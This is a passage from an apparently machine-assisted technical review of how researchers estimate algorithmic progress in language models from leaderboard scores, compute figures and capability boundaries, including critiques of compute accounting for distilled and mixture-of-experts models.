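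Epoch AI uses the method, with different units, for its Capabilities Index, which it updates regularly. GPT-4 scores 126.0 on the index and o3 scores 147.3, compared with 1.60 and 2.51 in the paper, so one of the paper's units is roughly 23 index points. Several of the 2026 estimates of how far open-weight models lag came from the index or a computer security version of it. New results can also change older models' scores, so studies that use the index should record when they downloaded it.

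#### From capability to algorithmic progress

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues split capability into a part due to training compute F and a part due to everything else:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is what they call algorithmic quality. They estimated k from models of different sizes within one family, because these share data and methods. They could then calculate b for every model with a compute estimate and see how fast b rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

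For the models that set capability records, Δb was 0.297 and the average k was 0.168, so the factor is e^1.77, or about 6 a year, with a plausible range of 1 to 50. A second estimate uses the models with the highest b so far, whether or not they were the most capable, and so includes smaller models that do very well for their compute. It gives a factor of about 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

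The result depends heavily on k:

| Source of k | k | Yearly factor, most capable models | Yearly factor, highest b |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 30 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6 | 9 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

All three families come from Meta, and each has only four models. Ho and colleagues could not explain why k was so much lower for Llama 3.1 and trusted that estimate less. The last row uses many more models, but it probably understates algorithmic progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the calculation counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute.

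Two other approaches gave higher figures. A regression of capability on compute and date gave a factor of 20 a year, with a range of 7 to 40, though the effects of compute and date are hard to separate because compute grew over time. Direct comparisons of models with similar capability gave factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. Such comparisons can be very misleading over short periods. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the factor would be over 200 million.

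Errors in compute figures can also distort the estimate based on the highest b. Underestimating a model's compute makes its b too high, so the models with record values of b are likely to include some whose compute was underestimated. This raises the estimated pace if the errors grew over time, which is possible because developers have become more secretive about compute.

All these calculations except the direct comparisons assume k stays the same as methods improve. If a new method helps large training runs more than small ones, k rises and no single yearly factor applies at every scale. Ho and colleagues had too few frontier models trained with widely different amounts of compute to test this.

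## Estimating algorithmic progress from leaderboard scores

Scores rose between 2023 and 2025 partly because developers used more training compute and partly because they used it more efficiently. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with a regression on 809 models, most of them from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Their main estimate is that reaching the same MMLU-Pro score took about 7.5 times less compute in late 2024 than in early 2023. For parts of the sample, their coefficients imply factors from 1.7 to 51.

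The size of this factor matters for forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress with no additional chips or human researchers. They could in 49% of the simulations, but the share ranged from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest assumed efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The assumed rate of efficiency gains affected the result more than any other input, and existing estimates of it differ by an order of magnitude.

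### How the regression works

To allow for saturation, Mertens and colleagues convert each normalised MMLU-Pro score y, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

Y = ln(y / (1 − y)).

A score of 50% becomes 0, Llama 2 70B's 30.2% becomes −0.84, and GPT-4.5's 84.6% becomes 1.70. They then fit

Y = constant + β log C + δ + ν + ε.

C is training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, and the logarithm is to base 10. The period effect δ is the same for all models from one period. It is 0 for October 2022 to September 2023, and the regression estimates it for October 2023 to June 2024 and for July 2024 to March 2025. The developer effect ν has a separate value for each of ten major developers and for each of three groups of other developers, which are grouped by the average compute of their models. ε is the residual for the individual model.

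The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That would take a model from 30% to 49%, or from 80% to 90%.

To express a period effect as a saving in compute, one asks how much extra compute would have raised the score equally. Multiplying compute by M adds β log M to the log-odds. Setting this equal to δ gives

M = 10^(δ/β).

For the last period δ is 0.692, so M = 10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877, or about 7.5. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the yearly factor is about 3.5. The standard error of δ is 0.128, which gives a 95% interval for M of 3.6 to 16, counting only the uncertainty in δ. The true range is probably wider, because β is uncertain too.

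The middle period has a δ of 0.702, slightly higher than the last one. These point estimates imply that all the shared progress occurred by the first half of 2024 and none in the following nine months, but the errors are large enough to allow a steadier rise. The data would also understate some late progress, because derivatives of old base models have recent upload dates and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which began to appear in the last period.

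### Scale, developers and individual models

The regression can split the difference between any two models into its parts. Mertens and colleagues did this for the best models of the first and last periods, and for the models that reached a score of 15% with the least compute:

| Change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Least compute for 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
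| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute would alone have raised the log-odds by more than they actually rose. The model effect is 1.3 lower for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2 70B. By the published coefficients, GPT-4.5 was about 0.5 below what the regression predicts for an OpenAI model with its compute, while Llama 2 70B did better than the regression predicts for a Meta model.

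Mertens and colleagues also report that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, or more exactly 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point. The published coefficients give both figures if the starting point is about 10¹⁸ operations, near the bottom of the range in the data, but they give 52% and 81% if it is 10²². The breakdown in the table needs no starting point, so it is better evidence that scale mattered most.

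Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, because most entries differ far less in compute than Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 do. Shared progress explains 3–10%, depending on the sample, and developer effects explain 14–34%.

The developer effects convert into compute in the same way. DeepSeek needed 2.3 times less compute than small developers outside the main ten to reach the same score, and Microsoft and Nvidia needed about 61 times less. Mertens and colleagues call this advantage a "secret sauce".

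Compute efficiency also varies among models from the same developer and period. The 90th and 10th percentiles differ by a factor of 41, enough to separate a score of 30% from one of 60%. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as reasons. But ε also includes any errors in the compute figures and accidental effects of the test setup, so not all of this difference reflects how well a developer trained its models.

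### Four samples, four rates

Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on the 122 models from major developers, and on the halves of that group below and above its median compute. They convert only the result for the full sample into a compute factor. Applying their formula to the other coefficients in their table gives:

| Sample | Models | β | δ for the last period (standard error) | M | 95% range from the error in δ |
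|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5 | 3.6–16 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2 | 0.7–7.2 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7 | 0.25–12 |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 (0.271) | 51 | 3.7–700 |

The four factors run from 1.4 to 11 per year. Their ranges overlap, so the true rates may be closer together than the estimates. The data are compatible with no progress for the major developers as a whole and for their smaller models. Standard errors clustered on ten or fewer developers are unreliable, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

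The factor of 51 is largely due to a low β. The formula divides by β, so when compute is only weakly related to scores, even a modest period effect implies a large saving in compute. With the β estimated from all 122 models, the same δ of 0.799 would give a factor of 8. Returns to compute may be lower among large models. But random errors in the compute figures would also bias β towards zero, and this half of the sample includes the proprietary models, whose compute is often a guess.

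The gap between 7.5 and 2.2 suggests that much of the "shared" progress took place outside the major companies. The other 687 models come from smaller developers and people who adapted existing models. They could have raised their scores at a given amount of compute by switching to better base models, fine-tuning them better or training for the test.

The split between shared progress and developer effects is also partly arbitrary. If a company released no models in the first period and good ones later, the regression can attribute the gains from better methods to the company instead of the date.

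Developer effects can change even more than period effects. Nvidia has the highest developer effect in the full sample. In the sample containing the larger half of the models, Nvidia appears to be the reference developer, and the other nine developers' coefficients are all at least 2.0 higher. In terms of compute, even the lowest of the nine would be about 22,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. The most likely explanation is that this half includes very few Nvidia models and that they scored badly.

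#### The cheapest model to reach 15%

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute any model needed to reach a normalised score of 15%. Among major developers, this minimum fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When they included small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold, though they mention this result only in passing and do not name the model.

An 8,000-fold reduction from Flan-UL2's training compute leaves about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 2.6 billion tokens. Llama 2 7B used over 5,000 times as much compute and scored only 9.6%. A model that scores above 15% with only 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations almost certainly got its abilities from a larger model, unless its compute figure is wrong.

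As with record scores, the more models one searches for the lowest compute used to reach a given score, the more likely the record is to come from an error, either an understated compute figure or an inflated score.

### Whose compute counts?

Minitron 4B shows how much estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the rules for counting compute. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made it from Nemotron-4 15B, a 15.6-billion-parameter model that the company had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. Nvidia removed the parts that contributed least to the larger model's output, then trained the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original, a method called distillation.

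Three ways of counting give very different results:

| What one counts | Operations | Compared with Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 53 times less |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 24 times less |
| All of this and training the teacher | 7.5 × 10²³ | 6 times more |

Mertens and colleagues use the figure in the top row, which excludes both the teacher's training and the compute needed to run the teacher. The teacher has to process every token so that the student can imitate its output. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, more than the student's own training. Adding the teacher's training turns the 50-fold fall into a sixfold rise.

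The top row also conflicts with how the regression treats other derivatives. Mertens and colleagues assign a fine-tuned Llama all the tokens Meta used to train the original. Minitron also inherits its parameters from an earlier model, but they count only its own 94 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for its database of models, includes the compute of any pretrained model developers use as a component.

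Which count is right depends on the question. Someone who already has a strong model to start from, in this case Nemotron-4 15B, can make a Minitron with about 5 × 10²¹ operations. That count is the relevant one for predicting how quickly low-compute models will spread, but it doesn't apply to someone who has no such model. Muralidharan and colleagues report a compute saving of only 1.8 times for training the whole family of three models, because the family includes the teacher.

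Counting the teacher model's training compute would make Minitron 4B look about 300 times less efficient, which is more than Nvidia's estimated 61-fold advantage in the regression. Part of Nvidia's "secret sauce" may therefore be the compute used to train its larger models.

### Doubtful compute figures at the top

The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, comes from LifeArchitect.AI. According to Thompson (2026), who runs the site (and is not the Thompson who co-wrote the regression paper), the method combines prices, chip supplies, rumours, private information from companies and benchmark results, including MMLU-Pro scores.

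Using MMLU-Pro scores to estimate the size of training runs makes the argument partly circular. If someone assumes a training run was large because the model scored high, a regression will then show that large training runs produce high scores. Epoch AI also sometimes estimates compute from benchmarks, but warns that analyses of how benchmarks relate to compute should exclude those estimates.

Thompson says a parameter count listed as 2 trillion could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 trillion, and points out that xAI later confirmed the site's estimate of 3 trillion for Grok-3. But the site's *Models Table* page still lists Grok-3 at 928 billion, so the figure a researcher gets may depend on where and when they look.

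Hardware estimates provide a separate check on the compute figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 to 165 days. Each H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of that maximum. This implies between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ operations, so the figure in the regression is 6 to 43 times too high. Even at full speed, 100,000 processors could have performed only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 165 days. Epoch AI also lists Grok-3, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ operations.

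With the lower figures and the same coefficients, compute would account for 1.6 to 2.3 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. That would still be most of the rise, but compute's estimated contribution would no longer exceed the total.

#### DeepSeek V3 and the rerun without these estimates

When Mertens and colleagues removed the models with LifeArchitect.AI estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best model in the last period, with a score of 73.2%. They again found that compute contributed most, at 1.5 points of log-odds. The table for this rerun contains an error. Its parts add up to 1.2, but the printed total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply a rise of 1.8.

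A more important problem is the compute figure for DeepSeek V3. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025). The regression uses 10^25.8 operations, which matches 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion. Epoch AI's rule is to count only active parameters, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eighteenth as much.

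Only the lower figure is consistent with the hardware. DeepSeek used 2.788 million processor-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At the chip's peak 16-bit speed, as listed by Epoch AI, those hours allow at most 10²⁵ operations, a sixth of the figure in the regression. DeepSeek did much of the training at 8-bit precision, which doubles the peak speed, but the figure in the regression is still three times the maximum at that speed.

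With the corrected compute and the same β, scale accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8 points between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek V3. Shared progress would then contribute more, at 0.7 points. This correction is rough, because recalculating compute for every mixture-of-experts model in the data could also change β. But it means the rerun supports the main finding much less than it appears to.

Counting inactive parameters also hides algorithmic progress, because the regression treats DeepSeek V3 as if its developers had trained the whole network on every token. This may be one reason DeepSeek's developer effect is so small.

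### Reasoning models and better data

Mertens and colleagues excluded 10 reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. The exclusion is sensible for a regression on training compute, but it leaves out one of the most important advances of the period. When they included the 10 models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

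Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold with no loss in performance. This change alone would exceed the 7.5-fold gain the regression finds for the whole period. Epoch AI calls the estimate rough and notes that it varies by benchmark. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, which offsets part of the reduction in training compute.

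The formula for compute counts a trillion tokens of raw web text the same as a trillion tokens of carefully filtered text, so any benefit from better data appears as a period, developer or model effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from barely filtered web text to data that is heavily processed and often generated by other models.

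Microsoft's Phi models, a prominent example of training on synthetic data, may help explain the company's 61-fold advantage. Synthetic data again makes it unclear whose compute to count, because if a larger model wrote the training text, some of that model's compute went into the smaller one. Epoch AI leaves open whether to include it.

Training data that resembles the test affects the regression in the same way as data that makes a model more capable. The regression does not correct for training on the test task, so part of the 7.5 figure may come from such training.

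### What the robustness checks test

Mertens and colleagues tried several variants of their regression. Two asymmetric versions of the log-odds conversion gave very similar results. Replacing the three periods with quarters, or with a smooth trend in months, made little difference to the developer effects or to the share of variation that each factor explains. Adding IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the main developers also made little difference.

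On MATH Level 5, with 785 models, the compute saving from shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between a developer's more and less efficient models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Compute still explained about three quarters of frontier performance. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

These checks test the form of the equation and the choice of benchmark. All but the rerun without LifeArchitect.AI's figures use the same compute data, so they cannot reveal a mistake in how that data accounts for distilled models or mixtures of experts.

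Mertens and colleagues also checked whether β changed over time, as it would if new methods helped large training runs more than small ones. When they let β differ by period, it rose from 0.642 in the first period to 0.802 in the last. The increase was not statistically significant, and they conclude that there is no evidence of a change. But the standard error of 0.193 is larger than the increase of 0.160, so the test could easily have missed a real change. If both estimates are right, the saving from newer methods grows about 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

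### Why other estimates differ

Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more than the results of any one study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a single study from 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on restraining advanced AI, gives 3 to 60. Epoch AI's survey in *The least understood driver of AI progress* found error ranges from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

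Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average that gives more weight to the lines its author trusts most.

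In the data of Mertens and colleagues, switching from the average model to the record quadruples the estimated rate, with the same benchmark and the same source of data. Their average across all models implies a factor of 3.5 a year. The least compute needed to reach 15% fell 50-fold in about 18 months, which is a factor of 14 a year and close to MIRI's median.

The record shows only how soon the most efficient developer can match an old result. It includes distilled models and often depends on very few data points. Epoch AI notes that this method has sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000 a year.

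Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured prices instead of training compute. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. When they kept only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the decline in hardware costs, about 3-fold a year was left for algorithms. This is close to the 3.5 from the regression, but it measures savings in running a model rather than in training it. A developer who trains a smaller model on far more text can reach the same score at a lower running cost without saving any training compute.

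*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families with the length of tasks the models can complete. Its estimate of algorithmic progress was also about 3.5× a year. The combined capability scale of Ho and colleagues gave about 6× a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | Training compute for the same MMLU-Pro score, on average | 3.5 |
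| Mertens and colleagues, major developers | The same, without smaller developers | 1.6 |
| Mertens and colleagues, record | Least training compute for a score of 15% | 14 |
| MIRI | Least training compute for each level on the Intelligence Index | 16–60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running open models, without hardware gains | 3 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Training compute for tasks of a given length | 3.5 |

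Differences between developers are another source of disagreement. Many studies assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could make one well-known estimate up to nine times too high. The regression by Mertens and colleagues allows for such differences by including developer effects.

#### Progress that depends on scale

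A yearly factor may also be the wrong way to describe progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Researchers switched from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers, which nearly all current language models use, and they found a better balance between model size and training data.

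Both changes save more compute at larger scales. In the experiments, Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If developers adopt such a method and then keep increasing compute, its measured benefit grows every year even if nobody invents anything new.

The 88% figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated to 10²³ operations from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸. The two changes also explain little of the 7.5-fold gain in the regression, because most developers had adopted both before its data begin in October 2022. Better data and additional training after pretraining more likely explain the gains since then.

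Still, if later methods also work best at large scale, the regression's factor for a period partly reflects how much compute developers were using then. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what would happen if compute stopped growing. Algorithms that need ever larger training runs would then bring no further gains. But developers may have favoured such algorithms only because they expected compute to keep growing, and with a fixed supply they might look for methods that make better use of small runs. The leaderboard's data cannot show whether this would happen, because frontier training compute grew throughout the period covered.

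## Estimating the best score attainable with a given amount of compute

The regression by Mertens and colleagues describes the average model at each level of compute, but a developer planning a training run needs to know what score a model could reach with that much compute and good fine-tuning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this score from the leaderboard's archive. For each version 2 test, it fits a capability boundary at the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed.

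### Averages, records and quantiles

An average over the archive includes many models whose makers barely improved them or made them worse. The table shows how much this matters at 10²⁴ operations, about 12 times the compute for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The boundaries are from Zhang and colleagues, and the medians come from refitting the same curve to their data with the quantile set to 0.5. All figures are raw percentages, uncorrected for guessing.

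| Test | Median | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 53.8 | 82.8 |
| BBH | 55.1 | 70.0 |
| MATH Level 5 | 20.6 | 53.9 |
| GPQA | 31.5 | 42.4 |
| MuSR | 42.0 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.8 | 56.3 |

On MATH Level 5, the boundary is more than twice the median, so a typical model's score is a poor estimate of the best score attainable with this much compute.

The record score at each level of compute is also a flawed estimate because it tends to rise with the number of attempts, and a single odd entry can set it. For example, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct got 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best scores among models built on the same small Llama were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they argue that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated high score may come from leaked questions or tuning to the test. The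 model's name plays on slang for chasing benchmark scores, which hints at tuning.

Records are still the right choice for some questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, which depends on the best model available. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made this kind of forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used 38 models from version 2 of the leaderboard that also had Chatbot Arena ratings, and fitted their trend to the models that had beaten all earlier ones. To test the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of later record-setters, using either release date or compute to predict the first principal component of the scores, and then the scores from that component. The typical error was 8.2 points with release date and 10.5 with compute.

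So few models set records that the difference between those errors is not strong evidence. But dates may well predict the best score better than compute does, because they reflect both growing compute and improving methods. For the same reason, a developer cannot use a trend over time to estimate what a fixed amount of compute will achieve.

### How quantile regression finds the upper edge

Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, which pulls the curve towards the middle of the data. Quantile regression instead penalises errors above and below the curve differently. Let r be a model's score minus the boundary at its level of compute. The "pinball" loss is

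loss = τr if r is positive, and (τ − 1)r if r is negative.

Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.98, so a model 10 points above the boundary adds 9.8 to the total loss, while a model 10 points below adds 0.2.

Suppose a share p of the models lies above the boundary. Raising the boundary by one point subtracts 0.98 from the total loss for each model above it and adds 0.02 for each model below. The loss stops falling when 0.98p = 0.02(1 − p), which gives p = 0.02. The best boundary therefore has 98% of the models at or below it.

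The kink at r = 0 makes this loss awkward for a computer to minimise, so the researchers used a smooth version, with scores as fractions and κ = 50:

loss = (1/κ) ln(1 + e^(κr)) + (τ − 1)r.

The smoothing moves the boundary up slightly, because a model 5 points below it now counts as about 8% of a model above it. In the full data, about 99.4% of the models are at or below the boundary, instead of 98%.

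The boundary itself is an S-shaped curve:

boundary = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz).

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's training compute, y₀ is the lowest possible value, and y₀ + L is the highest. The researchers require β to be zero or positive, so the boundary can't fall as compute rises. z excludes the compute for any later training, so all derivatives of a base model have the same z. The released data include enough information to estimate compute for 3,663 of the 4,576 entries.

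Zhang and colleagues compared the S-curve with three other shapes. They fitted each shape to models from one period, then grouped later models by compute and measured how far the share below the fitted line was from 98% in each group. The average error was 3.6 percentage points for a flat line that ignores compute, 2.8 for a series of steps, 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 2.2 for the S-curve. So compute helps predict the upper edge, but even the flat line did not do badly by this measure.

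### Testing each boundary on later models

The researchers divided the models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, using only levels of compute that appeared in both.

The table shows the coverage errors, in percentage points, that the released code produces. A negative figure means too many of the newer models scored above the old boundary.

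| Test | First to second period | Second to third | Third to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −6.7 | −0.8 | +1.9 |
| BBH | +1.4 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| MATH Level 5 | −5.0 | −1.2 | −3.1 |
| GPQA | +2.0 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| MuSR | +1.6 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Coverage stayed within 2 points of the intended 98% on four of the six tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the boundaries for these four tests are comparatively stable.

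This result is weaker than it sounds. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a positive error can't exceed 2 points. The +2.0 for GPQA means that no newer model scored above the old boundary, which would also happen if the boundary were far too high. The test does show that few newer models scored above the old boundaries, which is the more important finding for anyone looking for progress.

On MATH Level 5, about 7%, 3% and 5% of newer models scored above the previous period's boundary in three successive comparisons, rather than the intended 2%. IFEval had a large shift in the first comparison and none by the last. The rise on MATH could be due to better methods for training models in mathematics, training aimed at the test, or a change in which base models people submitted.

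Many of the models from early 2025 were also built on older base models. Llama 3 8B was the base for 197 of them, and for 167 models in the first period. Much of the comparison therefore measures whether people had become better at fine-tuning the same base models.

The stable boundary on MMLU-Pro is compatible with the 7.5-fold compute saving that Mertens and colleagues found on the same test. They found no further gain in the last period of their regression, which covers the same months as the second, third and fourth periods here. Both studies are consistent with most of the progress on MMLU-Pro at a given amount of compute having come before mid-2024.

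On version 1, by contrast, the boundaries for GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first two of the four periods that Zhang and colleagues defined. All six tests had levelled off by the third period, when more compute brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU. The researchers take this as a strong sign that the other tests were too old or badly contaminated. A stable boundary may therefore mean only that a test can no longer show improvement.

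### A check on 2,400 models absent from the board

Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 open-weight models that were not on the leaderboard, using the same evaluation pipeline. These models came out between April 2024 and March 2026, so many are newer than anything in the archive. The researchers mostly chose the most-liked Hugging Face models that would run in the harness, and added some recent releases by hand, including the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 and models from Nvidia's Nemotron series.

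This is a useful check because the models were selected differently. Nobody had to submit them, and people who like a model need not care how it ranks.

On most tests, the best of the additional models generally did not exceed the boundaries from the leaderboard. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mainly among models with the most training compute, with little sign of improvement among those with less.

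This check has the same weakness as the comparison between periods. An accurate 0.98 boundary should have about 2% of models above it, so finding almost none there could mean that the boundary is too high for this group. The result is good evidence that the old boundaries had not become too low for these models, but weaker evidence that they were accurate.

It also includes fewer new base models than the dates imply. The paper's breakdown by base model covers only 1,346 models, although Hugging Face lists the released dataset at about 2,450 rows. The largest group is 143 derivatives of Mistral 7B v0.3, while Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3-3B, all from 2025, together account for 171 models. Even if every model in the "others" category had a new base, models with new bases would make up only 22% of the total in the breakdown.

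Using the leaderboard's pipeline makes the scores comparable, but it may also hide progress. The boundary looked stable on the four multiple-choice tests, where reasoning models cannot reason before answering. The boundary rose on MATH, where models can write out their work. Retesting some of the newer models on the multiple-choice tests, and letting them reason first, would show whether the stability comes from the models or from the test setup.

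#### Updating the boundary at lower cost

Testing every new model is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose a smaller sample to test. They assume that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters. Their program starts with a few models at different levels of compute, then repeatedly adds the model that most reduces uncertainty about the curve per unit of testing cost. It also favors models from levels of compute that are underrepresented in the sample.

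Using about 20% of the full testing budget gave nearly the same boundaries, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR. This could make it practical to continue the series after the leaderboard's closure. But the program selects from a list of known models, so it cannot correct for models missing from the list.

### Have small models caught up?

The same data support opposite answers on different tests. To study size, Zhang and colleagues fitted a boundary that depends on a model's parameter count and release date instead of its compute:

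log-odds of the boundary = α + βx + trend(t) + δg + θxg.

Here x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, t is the release date, and g is 1 for later models and 0 for earlier ones. The effect of size is β for earlier models and β + θ for later ones. The fit combines the leaderboard's models with the newer ones that the researchers tested. It gives these boundaries for a model with 13 billion parameters:

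| Test | Boundary at the earliest date | Boundary at the latest date | Effect of size, early | Effect of size, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Small models do almost as well as large ones on MATH, but size still matters a great deal on MMLU-Pro, so neither benchmark alone is enough to judge how much size matters in general. The latest date in the data is about a year after the leaderboard closed, so the 94% figure is not a result for March 2025. It also comes from the end of a fitted trend, where such estimates are least reliable.

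Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of ability each test requires. MMLU-Pro depends heavily on knowledge, and official base models were already close to the boundary for fine-tuned ones, so further training added little. On MATH and IFEval, base models were far below that boundary. This fits the idea that a small model can learn to reason through a problem or follow instructions but has less room to store facts.

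Another reason the gain on MATH is small is that scores there are already close to the maximum. In log-odds, size had a larger effect on MATH than on MMLU-Pro in the later data. If the fit uses natural logarithms, going from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters would raise the boundary from 94% to 98% on MATH and from 52% to 70% on MMLU-Pro. Size may therefore still matter for mathematics, and a harder test could show a large gap between small and large models.

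The researchers also counted how many models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model up to that date. Hooker (2025) had used a similar chart of version 1 scores to argue that bigger models no longer reliably do better. On version 2, large models scored below the best smaller one much more often on MATH than on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. But the method favours small models, because it compares every large model, including poor fine-tuned versions, with the best small one. Comparing the same quantile in each size group would be fairer.

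A small model can also take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses enough text, as Meta did for Llama 3 8B. Some of the progress at a fixed model size therefore comes from more training data rather than better algorithms.

### How the mix of submitters changes the boundary

Quantiles are less sensitive to single outliers than records are, but more sensitive to weak entries. Suppose 100 developers each make a serious attempt at a model with a given amount of compute, and hobbyists submit 400 weak copies that all score lower. The top 2% of the 500 entries is 10 models, all from the serious group. The pooled 0.98 quantile is therefore only the 0.90 quantile of the serious attempts, whereas the record is the same with or without the weak copies.

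In general, if a share s of the entries are serious and all the others score lower,

quantile within the serious group = 1 − (1 − τ) / s,

as long as s is at least 1 − τ. With τ at 0.98, the result is 0.96 if half the entries are serious and 0.90 if a fifth are. Suppose the serious models' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. If their share falls from a half to a fifth, the boundary falls by about 2.3 points, even though nobody has become worse at building models. A real improvement of 2.3 points over the same period would not show up.

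The share of derivatives can also differ between levels of compute. Hobbyists mostly adapt small models, so weak derivatives may lower the boundary more at low compute than at high compute, and the curve would then exaggerate the benefit of compute. Fitting the boundary separately to official releases and to derivatives would help show the size of this effect, though there may be too few official releases to estimate their top 2% well.

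The large number of entries does not make every part of the curve reliable. Zhang and colleagues list only 26 base models with at least ten derivatives in any one period. An unusually good or bad base model can therefore shift the boundary at its level of compute, however many derivatives it has.

#### Methods that few developers have tried

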